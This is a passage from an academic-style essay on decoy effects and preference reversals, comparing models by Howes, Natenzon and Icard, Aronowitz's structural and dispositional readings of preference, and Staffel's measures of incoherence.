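*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2017) gives the same figure of 2/3 for an agent who knows how the gambles rank on probability and on prize. But this assumes that the three remaining orders are still equally likely, and knowing the ranks changes that. In the made-up example, the target is then better than the competitor with probability 5/6, so the ranks are stronger evidence for the target than the general argument suggests. Dividing the two smaller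 probabilities by the largest, and the two smaller prizes by the largest, gives four independent, uniform draws. The competitor is better only if both probability draws exceed both prize draws, which happens one time in six.

All of this depends on treating the gambles as random draws, but Wedell deliberately made the two main gambles nearly equal in value and placed a decoy next to one of them. A participant who knew this would have learned nothing from the decoy about which gamble was better. Similarly, a diner has little reason to be impressed by the Xi'an noodles if she suspects that the restaurant lists the Lanzhou noodles only to make the Xi'an ones look good. Someone using the model can defend people who fall for such decoys only by claiming that they rely on a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

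Whether the habit is useful depends on what the options are like elsewhere. Large prizes are often less likely. If the correlation between probability and prize were perfectly negative, the model's gambles would all be worth the same, and dominating a decoy would not be a sign of higher value. But Howes and colleagues found that the predicted effect stayed fairly steady until the correlation fell below about −0.9. The habit could therefore be useful in many environments, though the experimenters did not measure the ones in which the participants had learned to choose.

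### How well the model fits

When calculation noise is zero, the model produces no reversals, because the agent already knows what each gamble is worth and learns nothing more from the ranks. Reversals become more common as calculation noise grows and less common as ordinal comparisons become less reliable. The model also correctly predicts no effect for Wedell's control decoy.

Howes and colleagues fitted the model to Wedell's data with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. The best fit had a calculation noise of 0.35, an ordinal error probability of 0.1 and a probability exponent α of 1.5. The two main gambles have almost equal expected values, but with that exponent, and with utility equal to money, the agent's calculations for them would come to 9.07 and 8.23 before any noise.

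This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose all three numbers to match the data, including the reversal rates. In a stricter test, they fitted the model only to the inverse reversals and then used it to predict the ordinary ones. It predicted reversals in the right conditions, but more than people made.

Time pressure is another test of the model. In a 2012 experiment by Jonathan Pettibone, people had two, four, six or eight seconds to look at their options, and the decoy effect was weaker when they had less time. The model reproduces this if hurrying makes ordinal comparisons less accurate. But hurrying presumably makes mental arithmetic noisier too, which strengthens the effect in the model. Howes and colleagues reproduce Pettibone's result by increasing only the ordinal errors.

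The model does worse with phantom decoys, which people can see but can't choose. A phantom is better than the target, so under the model it should make the target look worse. In the made-up example, if a phantom beats the second gamble on both probability and prize, the second gamble is worth 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 on average, and the first is worth 0.1875.

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) found this pattern. They showed people three gambles for eight seconds, removed one and gave them two seconds to choose between the others. When the missing gamble had dominated the target, people chose the target less often.

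Pettibone and Wedell (2007) found the opposite when people chose between consumer products such as computers. A phantom significantly increased choices of the target in four of five conditions in their first experiment and two of five in their second. Of the 262 participants in the second experiment, 79 showed a clear increase, 27 a decrease, and 156 a mixed effect or none. Howes and colleagues take the 27 as evidence that at least some people chose rationally. This is a weak defence because Pettibone and Wedell sorted people by the size and direction of their effect, using arbitrary cutoffs, and the group that fits the model is the smallest.

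Scarpi and Pizzi (2013) may have found part of the explanation. In their study, the phantom increased choices of the target when people were told in advance that the best option was unavailable, but reduced them when people found out only after trying to choose it. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no straightforward way to distinguish the two situations.

### When a reversal costs something

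The main gambles in Wedell's problems were almost equally good. Farmer and colleagues wanted to know whether a decoy would still sway people when one option was clearly better. In their first experiment, 47 students and staff at the University of Manchester saw each gamble as two grids of 100 squares. Coloured squares showed the probability in one grid and the prize in the other. Participants could look at only one gamble at a time and had five seconds of viewing in total. The main gambles differed in expected value by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points.

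The researchers excluded five people who chose decoys unusually often. The remaining participants showed a significant decoy effect at differences of 0 and 3 points, but not at 6 or 9. The result at 3 points depended on the exclusions.

A second experiment, with 143 students in three groups, had no time limit and made the better option 0%, 20%, 100% or 300% more valuable than the other. One group read descriptions of the gambles in words and numbers, and for them the effect remained significant up to a difference of 100%. In one such pair, a 17% chance of 59 points was worth about 10 points and a 48% chance of 42 points was worth about 20. At 300% the effect disappeared. Another group, who saw grids, showed a smaller effect at the larger differences, but it was significant throughout. (For both groups, some of the results at large differences again depended on excluding people who often chose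 decoys.)

The last group had to pick the largest of three rectangles. The effect was only about 5% at the two smaller differences and disappeared at 100%. At 300% it was slightly negative, but that result is based on only 35 errors in 2,496 choices. Thirty-one of those errors were choices of the decoy, which the researchers attributed to inattention.

Some of these people chose a less valuable gamble under the influence of a decoy, so we can't excuse every reversal by saying that nothing was at stake. The model of Howes and colleagues can accommodate this, because a policy of using the ranks can be best on average and still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. But a large enough difference in value will be detectable despite the noise and will outweigh the ranks. If a decoy still matters when one gamble is worth twice as much as the other, the agent's calculations must be very noisy.

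### Whose ranking makes an option a decoy?

Almost everyone prefers more money and better odds, so it is easy to tell when one gamble dominates another. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) also studied choices where people disagree about which option is better.

They began by repeating Wedell's experiment with 150 students at the University of Michigan. To separate the decoy's influence from random switching, they calculated reversals as a share of all reversals and inverse reversals. A share of 50% would mean no effect. The share was 66% for decoys that were worse than the target in one respect, compared with 75% in Wedell's data. For decoys that were worse in both respects, it was 57% (95% interval 47% to 67%), compared with Wedell's 74%. The replication supports the effect, but less strongly for the second kind of decoy.

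Hao and Lewis then turned the same numbers into rescue plans after a hurricane, such as a 40% chance of saving 25 people or a 30% chance of saving 33. Among 51 students, the shares rose to 84% and 76%.

In an exploratory analysis of the gambles, students who reversed more often also chose gambles with a higher average expected value. Hao and Lewis see this as consistent with reversals being rational. However, the two main gambles in each problem were worth about the same, so students lost value mainly by choosing decoys. A student who chose a decoy couldn't show a reversal on that pair of problems, since a reversal means choosing the target both times. This alone would tend to produce the correlation, whether or not reversing is a good strategy. Hao and Lewis found no such relationship for the rescue plans.

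Two larger experiments, with 475 and 456 online participants, used a wider range of dilemmas, such as weighing the price of a laptop against how well its maker treated its workers. With the simpler kind of decoy, only 43% of the reversals and inverse reversals favoured the target in the first of these experiments. In the second, for which the researchers had increased the price differences and changed several other parts of the design, 93% did.

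In another dilemma, a sheriff has to release one of three robbers. One robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet, another robbed a child to help his own sick child, and the third robbed a child to help his sick parent. Most people in an earlier study thought a sick child was a better excuse than a sick parent, so the second robber was meant to be the target and the third the decoy. But for a participant who thinks a sick parent is the better excuse, the third robber dominates the second. If she releases the third robber, the experimenter will record that she chose the decoy, although for her he was the target.

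Hao and Lewis tested whether such differences could explain why the effect varied so much between dilemmas. They simulated 500 people whose rankings came from 57 students in the earlier study. The simulation reproduced much of the variation in how often people reversed and how often they chose decoys. But it predicted less consistent choices than people made, so differences in ranking are probably only part of the explanation.

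We can't identify the decoy effect from choices alone, because we must already know how the person ranks the options on each feature to tell which one is the decoy. Lanzhou noodles are a decoy for Aronowitz's diner only because she prefers the spices in Xi'an noodles.

### How robust is the effect?

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about ordinary choices from the decoy effect. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that the effect may occur only when every feature is given as a number, as with a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. The effect usually vanished when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. In one experiment, people chose between pictures of apples and oranges, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy.

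Yang and Lynn (2014) independently found no effect with pictures or verbal descriptions. In one of their problems, which was close to the diner's, people chose between a grilled chicken Caesar salad and a grilled steak Caesar salad, with another chicken or steak dish as the decoy. The diner may therefore be a less typical case than Wedell's gamblers, although Aronowitz needs her only as an illustration.

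Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures aren't surprising. People may care much more about other features, or may not notice that one option dominates another. On his view, properly designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the features. The model of Howes and colleagues gives this reply some support, since an agent who can't reliably compare her options on each feature should reverse her preferences less often. But unless we can measure how well people make these comparisons, it is too easy to explain away any failure this way.

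The largest recent test is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In a registered report, a journal accepts a study's plan before the results are known. The 2,293 participants chose between different highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars. For example, one apartment scored 7.4 for size and 5.7 for location, another scored 5.9 and 7.2, and a decoy for the first scored 6.3 and 5.0. The researchers varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, whether the table made it easier to compare features or whole options, and the order in which the options appeared.

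They found a robust decoy effect across these conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on the layout of the table. As Hasan and colleagues point out, current models take the features of the options as given and don't predict that such details of presentation will matter. The same is true of the model of Howes and colleagues.

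The evidence is less clear for purely perceptual tasks. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting a reversed effect when three stimuli are arranged in a triangle.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose the target and 50 choose the competitor. If a decoy then draws ten people away from the competitor, the target's share of the choices between the two original options rises from 50% to 56%, even though nobody has switched to the target. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably increase this relative share but seem to have only a weak effect on the target's share of all choices. Wedell's method avoids the problem by comparing the same person's choices from two menus of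 three options.

### Counting wins instead of estimating values

An agent can show the decoy effect without estimating what anything is worth. Decision by sampling, a theory that Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, uses no stable values. As Farmer and colleagues describe it, the agent compares options in pairs on one feature at a time and counts how often each option wins. Shubatt and Yang (2024) do assume that options have values, and they derive effects like this one from how hard the options are to compare. In their theory, two options are easier to compare when their features are more alike or when one comes closer to dominating the other.

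With only Wedell's two main gambles, each wins one comparison, the first on probability and the second on prize. If the 62% chance of $13 is added as a decoy, the first gamble has the highest probability and the smallest prize, so it wins twice. The second beats the decoy on probability and both others on prize, so it wins three times. The decoy wins once, because $13 is more than $12. If the decoy is the 78% chance of $10 instead, the first gamble wins three times and the second twice. A decoy that is worst on both probability and prize leaves the two main gambles tied at three wins each.

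These scores depend entirely on the menu, so a gamble has no number of wins on its own. Some evidence suggests that people choose in roughly this way. Noguchi and Stewart (2014) tracked people's eye movements and found that they tended to compare pairs of options on a single feature. Mezzadri and Woodford write in *Sources of imprecision* that a process of this general kind fits the results of many choice studies better than one that first values each option separately.

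Howes and colleagues accept that the brain might work like this. They suggest that comparing features could be an efficient way for a limited agent to cope with noisy calculations. If so, a model of wins and losses might describe how people carry out a strategy that Howes and colleagues' model shows to be rational.

However, the simplest version of the counting model has trouble explaining why Farmer and colleagues found that the decoy effect shrank as the difference in expected value between the options grew. A 17% chance of 59 points has the lower probability and the larger prize whether the alternative is a 24% or a 48% chance of 42 points. Each option wins the same number of comparisons in both cases, so the decoy should be just as effective when the alternative is worth twice as much. To fit the result, the model needs an agent who is sensitive to the size of the probabilities and prizes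 as well as their order, perhaps because she also compares them with amounts she remembers.

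## Two readings of one model: hidden preferences or dispositions to sample

Aronowitz adapts Howes and colleagues' model to the restaurant, where the diner has to estimate how much she likes each dish. We can then locate her preferences in two places, and which one we choose affects whether her preferences, or only her decisions, count as irrational.

### Preferences behind a barrier

On the structural reading, the diner has a fixed ranking of the dishes, with eggplant above Xi'an noodles, and those above Lanzhou noodles. This ranking obeys IIA, but she can't consult it directly. When she asks herself what she would like, she gets only a few random, imperfect glimpses of it, which psychologists call sampling.

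Since she is unsure of her own ranking, the menu can give her evidence about it. When she sees the Lanzhou noodles, she feels that the Xi'an noodles are similar but much better. A dish that clearly beats another is probably quite good, so she leans towards the Xi'an noodles. On this reading, the comparison gives her a hint about her values without changing them.

Aronowitz describes this as a barrier inside the agent, between the ranking and a smaller agent who makes the decisions and sees only what gets through. The diner lacks facts about herself, rather than a fact about the world such as whether it will rain.

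### Credences as tendencies to sample

The other reading comes from Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, who developed it for credences. He asked what it could mean for a brain to contain probabilities. In his view, anything that deserves to be called a person's subjective probability should reflect how likely things look to her, respond to evidence, and combine with her desires to guide her actions.

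Icard's answer starts from a generative model, a mental process that produces imagined instances of some kind of situation. A person's credence in an event is roughly the proportion of times her model would produce it. He calls this the Sampling Hypothesis.

His main example is a guess about what a room contains. The room may have a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, so there are 32 possible rooms. A simple neural network called a Boltzmann machine can generate them. It has a node for each object, and each node is either on or off. Each pair of nodes has a weight between them. The weight between stove and sink is 1.1, because they tend to occur together, and the weight between stove and chair is −1.1.

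At each step the network picks a node at random and adds up the weights that connect it to the nodes already on. If the total is n, the node comes on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ). If only the sink is on, the total for the stove is 1.1, so the stove comes on with probability of about 0.75. If the chair is on too, the total is 0 and the probability is 0.5. After many steps, the nodes that are on make up one imagined room. To sample rooms with a window and a lamp, we keep those two nodes on and let the others vary. A chair then appears in 81% of the rooms. If we keep the stove and the sink on instead, a chair appears in 24%.

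The number 0.81 describes how the network would behave over many runs, and no part of the network stores it. Icard compares this to a Galton box, an upright board with evenly spaced pegs. Balls dropped in at the top bounce off the pegs into slots at the bottom, where they pile up in roughly the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from that curve, but nothing in the box represents the curve.

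To answer a question, the person draws a few samples and reports whatever came up most often. To choose between options, she adds up each option's utility across her samples and picks the one with the highest total. The more samples she draws, the closer she comes to maximising expected utility.

### Complexity, imprecision and incoherence

Icard uses this account to answer three common objections to the idea that minds contain probabilities. One, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman raised in 1986, is that a person ready to update on any evidence would need probabilities for too many combinations. Even in the five-object example, there are 80 probabilities for one object given some set of the others. With 40 objects, there are over a trillion possible rooms. But the five-object network needs only ten weights, and a network of the same kind for 40 objects would need 780. Drawing accurate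 samples from a complicated network can still take too long, so Icard expects people to do it imperfectly.

Another objection is that nobody seems to have a credence of exactly 0.81 rather than 0.81001. Icard replies that a physical tendency can have an exact strength even if nobody, including the person who has it, can measure it. This explains how an exact credence could exist, but it doesn't answer Joyce's complaint about the urn of unknown coins that a precise credence goes beyond the evidence.

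The remaining objection is that people's judgments break the laws of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people think an English word is more likely to end in "-ing" than to have "n" as its second-to-last letter, even though every "-ing" word has "n" in that position. Icard points out that the tendencies of a single model obey the laws of probability automatically, as the proportions of balls in the slots of a Galton box do. But a person's answers can vary from one small set of samples to the next, and she may use different processes for different questions. If she recalls "-ing" words and "n" words separately, and "-ing" words come to mind more easily, she will give the wrong answer.

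On this account, her credences are coherent, but she uses her mental tools badly. Icard admits that this explanation of the "-ing" result is only a possible story. It also makes his hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis allows almost any incoherent answer if we can suppose that the person switched models.

### The evidence for sampling

Icard's main behavioural evidence is probability matching. Suppose a red light comes on in 70% of trials and a green one in 30%, and people have to guess which will come next. Their best strategy is to guess red every time, which would make them right 70% of the time. Instead, people often guess red in about 70% of trials and green in about 30%, which makes them right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

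Someone who draws a single sample and reports it behaves in just this way. If she draws two samples and breaks ties at random, she still guesses red 70% of the time. With three samples, this rises to 78%. Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) compared several decades of these experiments and found that people behaved as if they drew more samples when the stakes were higher.

However, a group can match even if none of its members sample. If 70 people always guess red and 30 always guess green, the group matches although every member is predictable. Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) therefore asked the same people to estimate the same quantities twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart than when they were made on the same day. This suggests that each guess drew on only part of what the person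 knew.

Perception also provides some evidence. When each eye sees a different image, people usually report seeing one and then the other. Samuel Gershman and colleagues (2012) used a sampling network related to the Boltzmann machine to reproduce the typical pattern of times between switches.

People don't always seem to sample. Icard imagines a die with five red sides and one green side. Almost everyone would guess that it will land red, but someone who drew one sample would guess green one time in six. Even with three samples, they would guess green two times in 27, or about one in 14 (Icard gives one in 54, which appears to be a slip). He suggests that people sample when a problem is hard enough but not too hard, and concedes that this is vague.

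A hiker who meets a snake is a harder case for him. Dangerous snakes are rare in the area, but she thinks of a bite first. Falk Lieder and colleagues (2014) proposed that people sample extreme outcomes much more often than their probability warrants. They estimated that a driver who sampled outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine 700 million outcomes of texting while driving to have an even chance of thinking of a disaster.

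But if credences are sampling tendencies, it is unclear what sampling an outcome too often means. The hiker may have a low credence that the snake is dangerous, which her sampling distorts, or her credence may really be high, at least the one that makes her jump. Icard leans towards the second view, although she would disagree on reflection. He is already choosing between the structural and the dispositional reading of a credence.

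### From credences to preferences

Aronowitz extends this idea to preferences by changing only the model's labels. On her dispositional reading, the diner's preferences are tendencies to draw certain samples, and the fixed ranking is only a convenient summary of them, like the bell curve in the Galton box.

Suppose the diner's samples lead her to rank eggplant above Xi'an noodles 60% of the time when the menu has only those two dishes, but 45% of the time when Lanzhou noodles are added. On the structural reading, she always prefers eggplant, and gets her preference wrong 40% of the time with the short menu and 55% of the time with the long one. On the dispositional reading, her preference leans towards eggplant on the short menu and towards Xi'an noodles on the long one, so she has no single preference to get wrong.

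In an example adapted from Icard's paper, sampling can produce a reversal even though the utilities stay fixed. A safe bet yields 0.9 units of utility whatever the weather. A dry-weather bet yields 2 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a rain bet yields 2 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The agent's credence in rain is 0.6, and she draws one sample before choosing.

| Bet | Expected utility | Chosen without the rain bet | Chosen with the rain bet |
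|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 60% | 0% |
| Dry weather | 0.8 | 40% | 40% |
| Rain | 1.2 | | 60% |

When only the safe bet and the dry-weather bet are available, she takes the safe one whenever she imagines rain. Once the rain bet is added, she never takes the safe one, because one of the other bets pays 2 in whatever weather she imagines. Adding the rain bet therefore reverses which of the two original bets she chooses more often. This shows that sampling easily produces menu effects, although the rain bet isn't a decoy, since it is the best of the three. Icard designed the example to distinguish sampling from the softmax rule, a standard formula in which the odds of choosing one option over another are the same on every menu.

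If credences are tendencies of a single generative model, they satisfy the laws of probability automatically. But preferences understood as tendencies might not satisfy IIA, because IIA compares preferences across menus and a tendency can easily vary with the menu. Aronowitz adds that applying IIA to a tendency may be a category mistake, since a tendency isn't a ranking.

### Three standards of rationality

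An ideal agent meets three standards: her preferences satisfy IIA, she makes the best possible decision with the information that reaches her, and her choices match her preferences. In the diner case, the agent meets some of these standards but not others.

| Standard | Structural reading | Dispositional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences satisfy IIA | Yes | No, or the standard doesn't apply |
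| The inner chooser does the best possible with what reaches it | Yes | No |
| Choices match preferences | Not always | Yes |

On the structural reading, the small agent behind the barrier does as well as any observer could with the same few samples. Aronowitz calls this "intra-internally rational". On the dispositional reading, the diner has no such excuse, because there is no barrier. An ideal observer could work out from her tendencies what she would choose after endless sampling, and could then choose more consistently than she does. Aronowitz tentatively counts this as doing better by the diner's own standards, because something would be badly wrong with sampling if more samples didn't lead to better choices.

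The same observer could also do better than the structural agent if we let him look behind the barrier. We don't fault the agent for this, because we have classed what is behind the barrier as information she lacks. So the difference in verdict depends on where we draw the agent's limits, as Aronowitz would expect.

The dispositional agent meets the remaining standard, that her choices match her preferences, but this is less impressive. If her preferences are whatever tendencies produce her choices, the two can hardly fail to match. Meacham and Weisberg's complaint about defining utility through preferences applies here too.

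It also matters which tendency we call her preference. The agent in Howes and colleagues' model compares options in pairs. A decoy changes her final estimate by giving her further comparisons, but it doesn't change how often she judges that the first option beats the second on a given feature. If her preference is the tendency of a single comparison, it stays the same when the menu changes, and she may choose against it. We get the verdicts in the table only if her preference is the tendency of the whole process, from the first sample to the final estimate. Aronowitz notes that the model contains several sampling processes, but for simplicity she concentrates on the comparisons of value. The additional processes strengthen Aronowitz's general point, because they mean that more than two things in the model could be called a "preference".

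### The individuation problem

We can now set out the problem as an argument:

1. A theory of approximate rationality must say in what way people are rational.
2. The answer depends on which parts of a person count as her utilities, credences and preferences.
3. Two ways of labelling the parts fit one and the same model, with the same inputs, calculations and choices, but give different answers.
4. Nothing in ideal decision theory, the empirical data or the general virtues of theories settles which labelling is correct.
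5. So unless we find some further criterion, the theory can't say in what way people are rational.

Someone might resist premise 1 by giving both answers, saying only that the diner is rational in two ways under one labelling and in a third way under the other. But researchers in this field usually want an answer that doesn't depend on the labelling. Howes and colleagues, for example, don't say that their defence of choice reversals holds only if we label the parts in a certain way.

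The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Aronowitz hopes there is a way to decide between the readings and doesn't claim to have proved that there isn't.

### Does the model hide anyone's tastes?

One objection is that Aronowitz has misdescribed what the agent doesn't know. In Wedell's experiment, people could read every probability and every prize, and they presumably knew they wanted more money, but they couldn't easily calculate what each gamble was worth. The hidden quantity in the original model is therefore the result of a calculation, not the chooser's tastes.

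This is right about the gambles, although in one sense even the gamblers' preferences are hidden. Someone who can't do the calculation doesn't know which gamble she should prefer given her desire for money, much as Savage's bettor doesn't know which bet on a digit of π to take. But if she gets it wrong, it is more natural to say that she made an arithmetic mistake than that she lacks access to her own values.

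The menu example suits Aronowitz better, because a menu doesn't list how much each diner will enjoy each dish. She also says that she has modified the published models. The objection therefore doesn't refute her two readings, but it weakens the evidence for them, because experiments with gambles support a model of hidden tastes only by analogy.

In *Random Choice and Learning*, Natenzon (2019) presents an economic model that explains menu effects as the best response of a chooser who is poorly informed about the utilities of her options. He tests the model on data from a 2015 laboratory experiment in which the biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played recorded calls to female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. Call B was faster, call A was more attractive in other respects, and call C was a decoy that resembled A but was much slower.

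| Calls on offer | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | |
| B and C | | 69% | 31% |
| A and C | 84% | | 16% |
| A, B and C | 55% | 28% | 17% |

When offered two calls at a time, the frogs chose B over A and A over C. When offered all three, they chose A most often. Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs were irrational.

Economists usually explain inconsistent choices by letting the utility of each option fluctuate at random. Natenzon shows that this can't explain the frogs' choices. A can have the highest utility of the three options only when its utility is higher than B's, so adding C can't increase A's share of choices. Among the frogs, adding C raised A's share from 37% to 55%.

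In his own model, each option i has a fixed utility μᵢ, and the chooser receives a noisy signal of it, Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ. She regards the options as random draws from one population and chooses the one with the highest expected utility given all the signals. When two options are similar, the errors in their signals are correlated and largely cancel out, so she can compare them more easily. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, gives the probability that she chooses i over j as

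Φ( √(p/2) × (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(1 − σᵢⱼ) ),

where p is the precision of the signals, σᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the correlation approaches 1, even a small difference in utility becomes easy to detect.

The frogs fit this pattern. They rank B and C furthest apart, but they made twice as many mistakes between B and C as between A and C, which sound more alike. A frog that is sure only that A beats C has some grounds to favour A over B, for the same reason that the target is attractive in Howes and colleagues' model.

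The model has seven adjustable numbers, and Lea and Ryan's full data contain only six independent proportions, so a close fit proves little. A better test left out one condition, in which the frogs could hear call C but couldn't reach it. The model predicted from the other results that 61% would choose A, and 61% did. The best model with fluctuating utilities predicted 42%.

Natenzon labels the fitted utilities the frogs' preferences, which is the structural reading. Someone who takes the dispositional reading could accept all his numbers but hold that a frog's preferences are its tendencies to favour one call over another.

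But it isn't clear that Natenzon's choosers are learning about their own tastes. In Hold That Thought's *Frog love and the decoy effect*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of a shopper who lacks information about a dishwasher because she doesn't have time to investigate every feature. Similarly, a frog in the dark has only a few minutes of calls to go on. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, says we can call the hidden value either "darwinian fitness" or "consumer utility". A male's fitness is a fact about him, not about the female's tastes.

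His model therefore gives Aronowitz a precise example of hidden utilities that produce a decoy effect, but whether those utilities are hidden tastes depends on the case. A diner who has never tried Xi'an noodles is partly ignorant about the noodles. If she has eaten all three dishes a hundred times and still can't decide, she is more plausibly unsure about herself.

### Is the dispute only about words?

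The two readings may seem to differ only over how to use the word "preference". On both readings, there is a ranking the diner would settle on after endless sampling, and she has a tendency to draw certain samples. If one person calls the ranking her preference and another calls the tendency her preference, they need not disagree about what the diner is like.

One reply is that the two readings disagree about what happens when she has more time to think. Suppose each sample favours eggplant with probability 0.6 and she goes with the majority. After one sample she chooses eggplant 60% of the time, and after 65 samples about 95% of the time. On the structural reading, the extra time revealed a preference she already had, while on the dispositional reading it changed her preference, or at least made it much stronger. Whether thinking changes what we want or helps us discover it sounds like a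 real question.

The reply only partly succeeds. On both readings she will choose eggplant 95% of the time, so we can't decide between them by watching her for longer. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki show that choices over time can distinguish an agent who is learning about a fixed utility from one whose utility changes, even when separate choices can't. But those are different models, which predict different patterns of choice. The structural and dispositional readings are two labellings of one model, so any sequence of choices that fits one also fits the other.

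The reply also assumes that the diner's preference is the tendency of the whole process. If it is the tendency of a single draw, it stays at 60% however long she thinks. Extra time then changes how closely her choices match the ranking she would eventually settle on, but it doesn't change her preference on either reading.

A common test for a merely verbal dispute is to drop the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "preference", we can still ask whether the diner made a mistake if she ordered noodles after a few seconds, and whether a friend ordering for her should follow her quick answer or the one she would give after thinking for a long time. People who agree about every fact of her psychology could disagree about these questions, and new definitions wouldn't settle them. A psychologist who only wants to predict her order can use either label. But anyone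 who says that she ordered irrationally, or that the friend chose wrongly for her, needs to say which of her answers counts and why.

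## Can closeness to the ideal, charity or simplicity decide?

The structural and dispositional readings of the diner predict the same orders, but we might still have a reason to prefer one. We could choose the reading on which she comes closer to the ideal agent, the one that makes better sense of what she does, or the simpler one. We can apply all three criteria without a new experiment.

### Distance from coherence

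To say which of two imperfect agents is closer to the ideal, we need to measure how far each is from it. Philosophers have worked on this mostly for credences. One motive is the problem of Savage's bettor, who must calculate a remote digit of π to comply with the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists respond by keeping the ideal, counting any departure from it as a failing, and adding a measure of how incoherent a person is.

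Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, measures an agent's incoherence as the distance between the agent's credences, written as a list of numbers, and the nearest coherent credences in the same propositions. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of the book, explains why it might be worth reducing this distance without getting it to zero. Coming second for a dream job is no better than coming last, but someone learning a language benefits from every bit of progress. Staffel argues that agents likewise benefit from every bit of progress towards coherence.

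Staffel considers four measures of distance. Absolute distance is the sum of the differences between the two lists. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Chebyshev distance is the largest single difference, and Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratios between credences. She points out that different measures can rank the same people differently.

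Suppose Carla and Dev have credences about a coin toss and the suit of a card. Carla gives heads and tails 0.6 each and every suit 0.25. Dev gives heads and tails 0.5 each and every suit 0.31. Carla can become coherent by lowering the two coin credences by 0.1 each, and Dev by lowering the four suit credences by 0.06 each.

| Measure | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0.20 | 0.24 |
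| Euclidean distance | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Chebyshev distance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Dev is more incoherent if we add up the errors, but Carla is more incoherent on the other two measures, which give large errors more weight.

Comparing how much money each could lose doesn't settle the matter. A bookmaker can sell Carla two tickets, one that pays €1 on heads and one that pays €1 on tails, for 60 cents each, and make a sure profit of 20 cents. He can sell Dev four tickets, each paying €1 on a different suit, for 31 cents each, and make a sure profit of 24 cents. Dev loses more in total, but he loses only 6 cents per euro of prize money on his tickets, while Carla loses 10.

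### Choosing a measure by what credences are for

Staffel responds by asking what credences are for. Jackson reports that she focuses on their roles in guiding action and representing the world. Staffel shows that, for any incoherent credences, we can choose a measure of distance on which some series of steps towards coherence makes the credences more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be, and also reduces the sure loss. This gives us a reason to choose a measure on which those steps count as progress.

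In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, the philosopher Jason Konek doubts that a smaller sure loss means better guidance. He discusses an example in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Joshua's credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. If he sells one ticket that pays €1 on heads and another that pays €1 on tails, each at the price he thinks fair, he takes in 40 cents and has to pay out €1. The nearest coherent credences by Euclidean distance are 0.5 and 0.5, and adopting them would protect him from any sure loss.

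Suppose he must now choose between two gambles. The cautious one yields 3 units of utility on heads and 4 on tails. The bold one loses 1 on heads and yields 6 on tails. Given the chances he knows, the cautious gamble is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 and the bold one 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6. If he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the bold gamble. After moving to 0.5 and 0.5, he values the cautious gamble at 3.5 and the bold one at 2.5, so he picks the cautious one, which is worse given the chances. He could have made the same mistake while still incoherent, by relying on his credence of 0.2 in tails. Raising his credence in tails to 0.8 would have made him coherent and still led him to pick the bold gamble.

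Staffel says her theory evaluates people and doesn't tell them how to change their credences, so she isn't advising Joshua to move to 0.5. But the example still shows that someone can get closer to coherence and choose worse. Konek thinks a small change to Staffel's strategy would fix this. He replaces the sure loss with a score for how well credences guide choices in general. He finds that if this score is similar enough to the score for accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both scores.

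However, all these measures depend only on an agent's credences, not on how the agent came to have them. Jackson discusses two logic students who each consider a tautology that neither can prove. One gives it a credence of 0.5, and the other, for no good reason, gives it 1. Only the second student's credence is coherent, but many people would say that the first student is more rational. Staffel suggests that the second student has the credence that it is rational to have, while the first holds hers in a rational way. If even a complete list of credences doesn't settle which student is more rational, it is unlikely to show which part of a person it describes, and that is what we don't know about the diner.

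### Adding up three standards

The structural diner meets two of the three standards for an ideal agent, since her preferences satisfy IIA and she makes the best of the information she has. The dispositional diner meets only one, since her choices match her preferences. If each standard counted equally, the structural reading would put her closer to the ideal. But the count depends on how we divide up the standards. If we counted matching her preferences on the short menu and on the long menu as separate standards, the readings would tie.

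Staffel discusses two strategies, which Jackson calls "bundle" and "piecemeal", for agents who have to meet several norms at once. On the piecemeal strategy, we measure the distance from each norm separately and then combine the results. This requires weights, and Aronowitz thinks any precise weights would be arbitrary. An agent's preferences can be consistent with one another, and its choices can be consistent with its preferences, but the fact that both are kinds of consistency doesn't tell us how to weigh one against the other.

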